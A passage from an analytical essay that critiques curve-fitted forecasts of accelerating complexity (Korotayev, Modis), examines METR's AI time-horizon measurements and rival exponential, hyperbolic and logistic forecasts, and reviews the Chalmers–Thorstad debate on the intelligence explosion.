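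### Why the fit is so close

In *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, Korotayev (2024) later applied his method to the early universe, where the pace of change slows after the Big Bang. He got an R² of 0.999996, but conceded that the correlation "seems too good". Each event in that series comes so long after the previous one that the gap between them nearly equals the time since the Big Bang. A rate defined as the reciprocal of the gap must then fall in proportion to 1/time, whatever the data. He concluded that this was not a good test for a singularity trend.

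He did not extend the concession to the milestones on Earth, but similar algebra applies to them. Suppose that one milestone comes x years before the singular date and the next comes qx years before it. The gap is (1 − q)x, so:

y = 1 / [(1 − q)·x]

If q is constant, this is a perfect hyperbola. Korotayev's constant of 2.054 corresponds to a q of 0.51, so each milestone is about half as far from 2029 as the one before. But q can vary a great deal without making the fit much worse. If q varied at random between 0.2 and 0.8, the factor 1/(1 − q) would vary only fourfold, while x shrinks from ten billion years to less than a hundred. A power law fitted to 27 such milestones would still have an R² of about 0.995.

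Korotayev's values are higher than that, so the spacing in the lists is more regular than in this random example. Modis's method of sorting dates into ever-longer buckets probably accounts for some of the regularity in his list. The exponent of 1 is also not very surprising, since any sequence whose intervals shrink by a roughly steady factor will give it. Its closeness to the exponent of 0.99 in the 1960 doomsday equation, which struck Korotayev, is weak evidence that population and milestones follow the same law.

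### A turning point the curve does not show

Korotayev interprets the singular dates as signs of an inflection point, after which the pace of change will slow down, so he does not expect change to become explosive in the late 2020s. His main reason is that world population stopped following its own hyperbola decades before the singular date. By 2024 he was writing that the milestones had also begun to slow down. LePoire, in *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, also expects the trend to break, as population growth did.

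The comparison with population is reasonable, but the milestone fit shows no slowdown. Korotayev's evidence for one comes from other work, including Huebner's count of innovations and Modis's own papers, so his re-analysis does not independently confirm Modis's peak.

His hyperbola can at least be tested. In 1995 the singular date of 2029 was 34 years away, so the next milestone should have come about 17 years later, in 2012, and another in 2020. If those milestones did not occur, the pace of milestones has already fallen below the curve.

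### The milestones that did not appear

Modis had always said that the exponential trend would fail this kind of test. Modis (2012) pointed out that it implied more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century. In a 2020 update, he reported that the milestones the trend predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018 had not appeared. Two years later he added those predicted for 2020 and 2021, making five missing milestones. He saw many small advances since 1995, but nothing comparable to the internet, DNA or nuclear energy.

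Modis alone judged which events counted as milestones. A more generous compiler might have accepted the smartphone as the milestone for 2008, but the exponential trend soon required several world-changing events a year, more than anyone could have kept finding. The explosive version of the trend has therefore failed, regardless of who compiles the list. This failure is consistent with either a steady or a slowing pace of change.

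Modis suggested in 2022 that the logistic's milestone for 2033 might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, together with a human mission to Mars.

### AI as the milestone of 2023

In 2025 Modis decided that AI had become a milestone in 2023. He also shortened his list to 14 human milestones, beginning with the domestication of fire 700,000 years ago, because the earlier ones had almost no effect on the fit. The internet is number 13 on the new list and AI is number 14.

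| Source of the figure | Gap after the internet (years) | Date of next milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Modis's exponential of 2002 | 13.4 | 2008 or 2009 |
| Korotayev's hyperbola | 17 | 2012 |
| Modis's date for AI | 28 | 2023 |
| Modis's logistic of 2002 | 38 | 2033 |

In Modis's favour, the logistic came closest, missing by ten years, and he had named AI as a candidate in advance. But the logistic also implied that the gaps between milestones had almost stopped shrinking, and on this it was less accurate than the exponential. The dates in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) make the last three gaps 46, 46 and 28 years, so the latest is 39% shorter than the one before it. The exponential predicted that each gap would shrink by 53%, while the logistic predicted that this one would shrink by about 10%.

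The 2002 list already contained three pairs of nearly equal gaps, each followed by a much shorter gap. The two 46-year gaps now look like a fourth pair, although the drop after them was smaller than the earlier drops.

Modis argues correctly that the gaps are shrinking more slowly than they used to. Over the whole series, each gap is on average less than half as long as the one before. But under his definition, complexity keeps rising as long as the gaps shrink at all. The internet has the highest complexity value in the series, 1/28 or 0.036, and no gap in his table is longer than the one before it. Complexity declines only where he extends the curve beyond the data.

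### A peak that moves with the calendar

The new fit has the same form as the old one, but its constants have changed:

| | 2002 fit | 2025 fit |
|---|---|---|
| Points fitted | 27 | 13 |
| Date of peak complexity | about 1990 | about 2016 |
| Ceiling on total complexity | 0.1375 | 0.1945 |
| Next gap (years) | 38 | 29 |
| Gap after that (years) | 45 | 40 |

Modis considers the results largely compatible, because the bell curves have similar widths and both peak close to the time of writing. But the second paper came 23 years after the first, and its peak is about 26 years later. Early fits to Sandberg and colleagues' simulated epidemic drifted in the same way. The ceiling also rose by 41%, as one would expect from the bias towards low ceilings that Modis described in 2007.

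Modis has also moved the predicted events. In 2022 he grouped AI, nanotechnology and bioengineering in a single milestone, expected in 2033. He now gives AI its own milestone and puts nanotechnology and bioengineering in the next one, around 2050, with neuroscience and quantum computing. The refit therefore adapts the theory to an event that came earlier than predicted, and does not confirm that complexity has peaked.

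Real confirmation is decades away. AI will have no complexity value until the next milestone, which Modis expects between 2050 and 2052. That would be a gap of 27 to 29 years, practically the same as the last one, so even if he is exactly right, the result will be another pause. The first clear decline would come with the milestone after that, which he expects between 2085 and 2092.

Modis concluded in 2025 that complexity had passed its peak, but is more cautious in the 2026 paper, writing that it has "possibly crested". Modis also calls the milestones a rough indicator and leaves open whether the acceleration will continue, level off or reverse.

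### Who chose the new milestones

The 14 milestones summarise 128 events. Three of the lists behind them come from the 2002 study: Sagan's, Boyer's, and the one that Modis compiled with the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz. A fourth list, of 25 events, came from ChatGPT, and Modis checked and edited it. A language model is trained on existing texts, including the kinds of timeline that Modis had already used, so its list isn't independent of the others. Modis also ran a separate fit on 56 "major" events, defined as those mentioned at least twice, so a ChatGPT entry could give major status to an event that otherwise appeared only on his own list.

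Modis emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates in the sciences. Apart from Boyer, the paper names two who contributed, John Walker and Peter Ratcliffe, along with a physicist and a chemical engineer. All four saw a list Modis had already drawn up, and each suggested only one or two additions, which he took as tacit approval. He later described the milestones as corroborated by world-renowned scientists, which is a strong claim to base on comments from four people.

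The date of the latest milestone is also open to question. The milestone combines AI with big data and social media, and Modis normally dates a milestone by averaging the events in its cluster. Social media had hundreds of millions of users more than a decade before 2023. If the average were 2015, the gap after the internet would be 20 years, closer to the exponential's 13.4 years than to the logistic's 38.

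Modis reports two main checks on his results. The first compares the fit to all 128 events with the fit to the 56 major ones, and the two give similar forecasts. As he explains, the major events largely determine the dates in both versions, so the comparison is a weak test. The second is an R² of 0.985 for the main fit. Modis had criticised Kurzweil in 2006 for relying on R², but here he partly answers that objection by also checking that the fitted values match the data in size.

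He gives no exponential fit. An exponential fitted to the same 13 values by ordinary least squares has an R² of about 0.98, almost as high as the logistic's, with one fewer constant. It puts the next milestone around 2040, compared with 2052 for the logistic. Both results depend mainly on the few largest values, so the new data provide little basis for choosing between the two curves.

### Coffee, dice and entropy

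In 2022, Modis offered a theory that might give a reason to expect a peak even if the data can't show one. It is based on entropy, a measure of disorder that never decreases in a closed system. He illustrated it with cream mixing into a cup of coffee, which the physicist Sean Carroll and two colleagues had simulated on a computer. Entropy is low before the cream is stirred in and highest once it has mixed completely, and the cup is easy to describe at both points. Complexity is highest in between, when swirls of cream run through the coffee.

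Modis defined entropy S as information content and complexity C as the capacity to take in information at a given time. He then proposed that complexity is the rate at which entropy grows:

C = dS/dt

If entropy follows an S-curve, complexity must follow a bell curve. But this leaves open whether entropy follows an S-curve and, if so, when it reaches the midpoint.

A later example uses a six-sided die that people throw for centuries. In Modis's account, wear first rounds the corners, so the die can also come to rest on a corner, and this seventh outcome makes it more complex. Eventually it wears down to a sphere, which lands the same way every time, and Modis calls this a state of maximum entropy. But by the information theorist Claude Shannon's formula, a throw with only one possible outcome has zero entropy, compared with about 2.6 bits for a fair die. Modis's sphere has maximum entropy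 only because he defines entropy as the running total of all past complexity, which can't fall.

Taken literally, the equation also conflicts with Modis's milestone fit. Each milestone's complexity is its importance divided by the gap that follows, so over that gap it adds its importance to entropy. If all milestones are equally important, entropy is a count of milestones, which has no upper limit. Modis gets an S-curve because he adds up the complexity values without multiplying them by the years they lasted. He accepts that the equation does not hold in general, since it would give zero complexity for any system in equilibrium, for example, and he offers it as a qualitative insight.

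A cup of coffee is also a poor model for human society. The cup is a closed system, but the Earth receives energy from the Sun and sheds heat into space. Modis acknowledges that the milestones describe an open system far from equilibrium. Even if the argument applied, its timescale would be too long to help determine whether human innovation peaked in 2016. Modis estimates that the solar system is 4.6 billion years old, will last about 5 billion more, and reaches peak complexity roughly halfway through its life. That would put the peak about 200 million years from now.

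### Population growth 25 years earlier

Modis also links complexity to world population. He fitted a logistic to the population since 1950, and its yearly increase peaks in 1997, about 25 years before his complexity curve. He suggests that the gap is the time a newborn takes to grow up and start contributing to complexity. He adds that the match does not prove that population growth drives complexity.

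It is weak evidence even for a connection, because one bell curve can always be shifted along the time axis until its peak lines up with another's. The result also depends on how one measures growth. The percentage growth rate of world population peaked in 1963, and adding 25 years gives 1988, which would have matched the peak around 1990 in the 2002 fit just as well.

A better argument for some link is that people produce innovations. Modis cites Hanson's claim that a declining population means declining innovation, but changes it to say that a declining rate of population growth means declining complexity 25 years later. This brings the forecast forward by decades, because Hanson's claim concerns the number of people, which the UN expects to keep rising until the mid-2080s. Charles Jones's model does use the population growth rate, but as a percentage.

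Modis also notes that the baby boomers, whom he defines as people born between 1934 and 1972, will have lived through the peak of complexity. He doubts that they caused it, because they added so little to world population. He puts the ratio of American boomer births to world population growth at 0.00123, but his own figures of 234.6 million births and growth of 1.9 billion give 0.123, a hundred times as much. His reason for dismissing the baby boom as a cause fails, though this doesn't show that the baby boom caused the peak.

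### Life after a peak

Researchers who expect a slowdown disagree about whether people should welcome it. LePoire thinks progress would continue at a calmer pace, with less stress from skills becoming obsolete and from companies releasing poorly tested technology. Modis thinks people will probably do less well when complexity is falling. He recommends slowing down now, through simpler living and lower consumption, so that the peak lasts longer and total complexity ends up higher.

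His claim about the total rests on earlier work in which he and Debecker fitted logistic curves to simulated data and found that curves with a lower growth rate tend to have a higher ceiling. Because the data were simulated, the correlation probably shows only that fits that overestimate the growth rate also tend to underestimate the ceiling. It gives no reason to think that slowing a real process would raise its ceiling.

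## Exponential, faster or levelling off: the measured AI trends of 2025 and 2026

Nobody can check Modis's latest forecast until about 2050, but a forecast about AI can be proved wrong much sooner because companies release stronger models every few months. Forecasters disagree about whether AI ability is growing exponentially, growing faster than exponentially, or about to level off.

### A score out of 100 has to level off

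Many tests of AI report the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. No model can score more than 100%, so the scores level off however fast ability grows. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026, according to the technology outlet QbitAI. Even if mathematical ability improves just as much over the next fourteen months, the score can rise by at most 2.4 points.

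A simple model of a test explains the shape. If C is the ability of the AI system and D is the difficulty of the test, then:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(C − D)))

When C rises by the same amount every year, the score follows a logistic curve over time. A forecaster who fits that curve will correctly find a ceiling of 100%, but that is the highest possible score on the test rather than a limit on AI.

Test designers respond by writing harder tests. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a 2025 newsletter article, points out that scores on the new test aren't comparable with scores on the old one, so they can't form a long trend line. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index addresses this by combining many benchmarks and estimating each one's difficulty together with each model's ability, and it has no maximum score. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen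 by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, with no levelling off so far.

A straight line on this index is still hard to interpret. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody can say whether AI is "improving exponentially" without a scale on which each extra unit is the same amount of ability, just as each degree Celsius is the same amount of heat. He thinks no such scale exists. Walsh made a similar objection about logarithmic scales for intelligence.

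### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a scale that at least has a familiar unit, time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the "50% time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives an AI system the same task six times and records how often it succeeds. Finally it fits a curve to the results for all the tasks. In a slightly rearranged form, the curve is:

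p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes.

This is also a logistic curve, but it describes how one model's success varies with task length. It has no bearing on whether AI progress will level off over time.

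The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model works on its own, and AI systems usually finish a task several times faster than people. It is also an average over quite different tasks. GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always solved about a third of the tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

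### Doubling times and how fast the forecasts separate

In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The doubling times, from METR (2026), depend on the starting year and on the tasks:

| Period | Original tasks | Enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

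The top right figure uses the old estimates for models released before 2023. In the other rows, some of the extra speed comes from the change of tasks. On the new set, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes the line steeper by lowering its start and raising its end. On 3 March 2026 METR also corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to its note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*.

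Forecasts depend heavily on which of these doubling times is used. The next table starts from 5.3 hours, the January estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Four months is a commonly used estimate of the recent doubling time.

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 17.5 hours | 57 hours | 11-fold |
| 4 months | 43 hours | 341 hours | 64-fold |
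| 89 days | 92 hours | 1,570 hours | 295-fold |

After two years, the slowest forecast gives about a week and a half of work and the fastest about nine months. But over a few months, the differences are smaller than the measurement error. For Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, the three doubling times predicted horizons of 6.8, 8.2 and 9.6 hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours that contains all three predictions.

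The interval is so wide because METR was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software engineering tasks in the set that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. To locate the 50% point, METR needs many tasks that are shorter than it and many that are longer. If a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve crosses 50% somewhere beyond them, where no tasks constrain it. The lengths of the long tasks are also less reliable, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

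Lee (2026) concludes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact, and reports that METR's David Rein warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy". A time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

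### One speed-up, or doubling times that keep shrinking

The fall in doubling time from 196 days to 131 and then 89 is consistent with either the start of hyperbolic growth or a single change of pace in 2024, after which growth would still be exponential. The three periods overlap, and those that start later include fewer of the slow years, so a single speed-up would be enough to lower the average each time.

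Reasoning models are a good candidate for a single change that sped up AI progress. They work through a problem at length before answering, and the first widely known one was o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. Companies trained such models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. Epoch AI tested four measures of ability for acceleration and found it in three. Those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and so provide the reward. The fourth, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

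The Capabilities Index also fits this reading. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay by Ramez Naam, cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At a steady 14 or 15 points a year, the horizon would keep doubling about every four months, with no acceleration in the doubling rate.

METR tested a hyperbola and a straight line against its data up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than either. This comparison is better evidence of exponential growth than the exponential's R² of 0.98, which a logistic could also produce. But the data end before most of the recent fast growth.

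The best-known forecast of faster-than-exponential growth is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a group called the AI Futures Project. In the accelerating version of the group's timelines model, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, the rest take 3.6, 3.24 and so on, and the whole series adds up to:

4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

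The horizon is then infinite. From Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours, this curve reaches 56 hours after one year and about 2,200 after two.

The blogger titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), objected that the group had little evidence for this shape and that the shape largely determined the answer. The starting horizon doesn't appear in the sum above, so the curve becomes infinite after 40 months whether today's models can do five-hour tasks or five-second ones. The forecast hardly depends on what AI can do now, so it makes poor use of data on current abilities.

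An infinite time horizon is less absurd than an infinite population. Cotra points out that long projects are much easier to break into shorter tasks than short ones are. A team can split a year-long software project into pieces that take a few weeks, but ten people can't usefully share an hour of debugging. If AI systems could reliably do 80-hour tasks, they might be able to manage projects of any length by dividing up the work. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it. Still, the horizon could rise sharply without a matching jump in ability, and an explosive curve would then partly reflect the choice of task length as the scale.

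Newer evidence for acceleration comes from inside Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that by October 2026 the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate covers tasks that are easy to measure, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. It also depends on unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that with public models alone, one could argue that the pace changed only once, with a jump at Mythos. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with its rivals, which can't continue once a company is in front.

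A second speed-up only about a year after the first would be a reason to take the hyperbola more seriously. But two speed-ups don't establish a smooth curve, and one company's results may not represent the whole field.

### An S-curve that failed within two weeks

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's midpoint was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. They concluded that a plateau was plausible but didn't claim to have shown that one was coming.

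Ge and colleagues' curve fits the horizons much more closely than METR's exponential does, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But they measured the errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR fits its logarithm. On their measure, a ten-minute error counts the same for a model with a three-hour horizon as for GPT-2, whose horizon was a few seconds. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the models of 2024 and 2025, and very little on those from the five years before. The three researchers acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

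Their curve also implies a ceiling, because a logistic curve levels off at twice its midpoint value. The leading models on either side of the June 2025 midpoint were OpenAI's o3, at 94 minutes, and GPT-5, at 138 minutes on the original tasks. A curve passing between them must have a ceiling between 3.1 and 4.6 hours. The paper is dated 9 February 2026, and METR added Opus 4.6 on 20 February. Even the bottom of METR's wide interval for that model, 5.3 hours, is above that range.

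An earlier result should have made them more cautious. In December 2025, METR published a horizon of almost five hours for Opus 4.5, which isn't among the 15 models. The interval around that estimate included the ceiling, so the result didn't rule the ceiling out, but adding the model would have pulled the curve upward.

Ge and colleagues' other model multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model's ability and one for reasoning. When two quantities multiply, their percentage growth rates add up, so total growth can look exponential as long as a new component takes over from an old one. Ge and colleagues put the midpoint of the language-model curve in November 2024 and that of the reasoning curve in June 2026. The combined curve follows METR's seven-month doubling trend until about July 2026 and then levels off.

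Models moved above both of those paths well before July. A seven-month doubling time from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes in November 2025 gives less than four hours in February 2026, again below the whole interval for Opus 4.6. Ge and colleagues' model therefore got the dates and the level wrong, but the idea behind it could still be right. Like Kurzweil, it describes progress as a succession of S-curves, but it adds that somebody has to keep finding the next one. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their model simply assumes progress will plateau without another breakthrough.

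METR argues that a logistic curve fits poorly because there is no evidence yet of slowing. Like Sandberg and colleagues, it warns against estimating a ceiling from early data. Its measurements rule out a ceiling of a few hours, but not one of several hundred hours.

### Tasks without an answer key

All of this concerns tasks that a computer can score. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that such tasks are too contrived to provide much evidence about real work, and that the people METR timed were a small and biased sample. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis praise the tasks but reject human time as a measure of their difficulty.

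These objections cast more doubt on METR's estimates of horizon length than on its trend. If every human time is three times too long, every horizon is too, and the doubling time doesn't change. The doubling time would be wrong if the proportional error grew with task length. Suppose that each tenfold increase in METR's times is really only a 6.3-fold increase in difficulty (10 to the power 0.8). A four-month doubling time would then become five months, but growth would still be exponential. The error could create or hide a bend in the trend only if that exponent changed along the scale, which is most likely among the longest tasks, where METR has timed few people.

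METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of its update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse where the work needs judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

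Companies' records of their own research offer a different check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in its November update, estimates how often AI agents complete real research tasks without help:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If we take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical task lengths for the two groups, we can use METR's formula to convert these percentages into rough horizons. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. But the 80% horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes, a rate of doubling in about a year and a half, as agents became much better at long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones.

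The 80% figures are extrapolated far below the length of the two-hour tasks, so they could easily be wrong. But Naam also gets 16 minutes for OpenAI in October, after adjusting upward for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes for Google. He finds that the 80% horizon has grown far more slowly than METR's trend. In METR's own tests, the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, so the difference in Naam's results may arise because real work is messier. That difference supports Marcus's complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph of 50% success doesn't address reliability.

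Naam calculates that benchmark-based estimates of the 80% horizon are 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap exists because METR times people who are new to the task. Someone who knows the project might be up to ten times faster, which would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. A fixed gap would matter little for long-run forecasts, because even a factor of 100 is fewer than seven doublings, which would take a little over two years at four months each. Naam's evidence that the gap is growing matters more, but it covers only a few months at one company.

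### Inputs that cannot keep growing

Spending on AI faces the same kind of limit as Price's count of scientists. A budget that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, and no company or country could keep paying for that. Power plants and grid connections also take years to build. Naam cites economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. If they are right, the acceleration should end when budgets stop growing so fast.

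Reinforcement learning may bring an earlier slowdown. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that growth in horizons will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. When it uses 1% of a training budget, a tenfold increase adds only 9% to the total cost. When it uses half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Companies could therefore scale it up very quickly only while it was a small share of the budget. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written essays on AI and computing power, also expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum.

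The argument about training budgets is a good reason to think this source of growth will run out, but engineers could still find another.

Cost is a further limit, because a long horizon is of little use if a person can do the job more cheaply. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget below which an AI system achieves more improvement than a person for the same money, and above which the person achieves more. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spend roughly $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed, though METR considers that figure very uncertain. Six AI models, each allowed up to $10,000, had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. The two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, improved the record by about 1% and 1.5%, while two older models made no real improvement. The contest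 is narrow, and people had already optimised heavily for it, so it is a hard test for any newcomer.

### Recent forecasts against the record

In January 2026 Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she thought her forecast was much too low and guessed over 100 hours.

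Cotra's first forecast may turn out to be the better one. Naam reports an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the strongest models available in late 2026 could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That is above Cotra's original median but within her range, and far below 100 hours. It is also close to the 43 hours that a four-month doubling time gives. But Todd derived his figure from Anthropic's capability index, not from timed tasks, so it partly relies on the trend it seems to confirm.

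Forecasters outside the AI companies have more often underestimated how fast AI would progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with a strong forecasting record, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That comparison also relies on benchmarks, so it doesn't show that the experts were wrong about how well AI does real work.

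*AI 2027*, by contrast, was too fast on task length. By Naam's account, its original curve had AI systems completing tasks that take people months by late 2026. If we read that as two months of work, it is about ten times Todd's estimate, or roughly a year ahead of events at a four-month doubling time. But the scenario seems to have been too slow on the pace of research, since Mowshowitz judges that the twofold speed-up METR found at Anthropic came several months earlier than *AI 2027* had it. The AI Futures Project has since revised its forecasts.

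## Whether the critiques reach the intelligence explosion

Even if the critics are right that milestones, inventions per person and economic growth have all passed their peaks, Good's argument would still stand, because it begins with a machine that can design a better machine, regardless of past trends. But it also assumes that each improvement helps enough with the next one, and some of the critics' evidence bears on that assumption.

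### How much each machine improves on the last

Chalmers stated the assumption explicitly as the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its creator, 49 generations are enough to exceed human intelligence a hundredfold. But Chalmers accepted that returns might diminish, so that a gain of 10% leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%. If the gains keep halving, intelligence ends up just 21% above its starting point, even over infinitely many generations. Every machine is still more intelligent than its creator, as Good said it would be, so his reasoning alone doesn't guarantee an explosion.

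Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for some type of system that people can build, and only for enough steps to reach superintelligence, perhaps a hundred. To answer him, a critic therefore has to show that returns fall too far within those steps, not just that physics rules out infinite intelligence.

Chalmers also conceded that the argument would almost certainly fail on a logarithmic scale of intelligence, so he restricted it to scales that fit ordinary intuitions about intelligence. He then restated it without referring to intelligence. The new version needs one capacity, such as programming ability, that helps to create systems with more of that capacity, and a second capacity that people care about and that rises with the first. This version is easier to test because researchers can choose a capacity they know how to measure.

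His evidence for the thesis was slight. He observed that Alan Turing's design ability was only relatively slightly greater than an average person's, yet Turing's led to a computer and the average person's to nothing of importance. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad did focus on the intelligence explosion in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He granted for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. But he disputed that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours.

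He found two faults in the Turing example. It comes from a single moment very early in the history of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. It also treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing, though many of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Both objections to the example seem right to me, but they leave the thesis unsupported without showing that it is false.

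Thorstad began his positive case by arguing that sustained accelerating growth is an extraordinary claim, so its proponents bear the burden of proof. He cited Modis's 2012 chapter and von Foerster's doomsday equation as reminders that fast growth tends to flatten out. This is a fair reason to start with a low probability, but it shouldn't settle the question, because researchers can try to measure whether this particular feedback is strong enough.

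Thorstad also argued that good ideas become harder to find, and compared research to fishing in a pond where the fish that are easiest to catch go first. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad accepted that machines would handle a large stock of knowledge better than people, but he held that ideas become harder to find because of the problems themselves, not the agents working on them, so replacing human researchers with AI would not bring back the easy ideas.

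Ideas do get harder to find, but discoveries can also expand research capacity. If they do, total research output can keep rising even as each unit of effort yields less. Thorstad himself noted that many models of explosive growth already include diminishing research productivity. The outcome depends on whether research capacity grows faster than ideas become harder to find.

Bottlenecks are a separate problem. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process runs at most ten times as fast. Physical constraints are another problem. Thorstad's example was Moore's law, which faces rising energy use, increasingly expensive factories and transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom. Better software on existing chips would avoid most of the hardware constraints, at least for a time, but it would not avoid bottlenecks.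 The dispute now centres on one bottleneck, the computing power that experiments need.

Finally, Thorstad argued that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cited work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. The number of transistors on the best chips increased by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became that much more intelligent.

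The board games are weak evidence for this, because the Elo ratings that measure playing strength are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Weather forecasts are better evidence, since their errors have natural units. But the feedback can work without each machine becoming much more intelligent. If better software halves the computing needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many.

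### When diminishing returns still give an explosion

Economists model this with the equation they use for research in general:

A′ = c·L^λ·A^φ

A is now the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour and c is a constant. As before, λ allows for duplicated work. The exponent φ is 1 − β in the earlier notation, so each percentage gain becomes harder when φ is below 1.

With a fixed number of human researchers and φ below 1, the growth rate A′/A falls as A rises. Now let AI do the research on a fixed stock of chips. Labour then grows in proportion to software efficiency, so we can replace L with A and absorb the other constants into c:

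A′ = c·A^(λ + φ), so A′/A = c·A^(λ + φ − 1)

The growth rate rises with A if λ + φ is greater than 1, which is the same as:

r = λ / (1 − φ) > 1

Here r is again the returns to research, now for AI software. If r is above 1, each doubling of research labour raises efficiency by more than enough to double the labour again. Ideas are becoming harder to find whether or not r is above 1, so we can't tell from that alone whether growth will accelerate.

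Each doubling of A takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. With λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes one year, the model gives these times:

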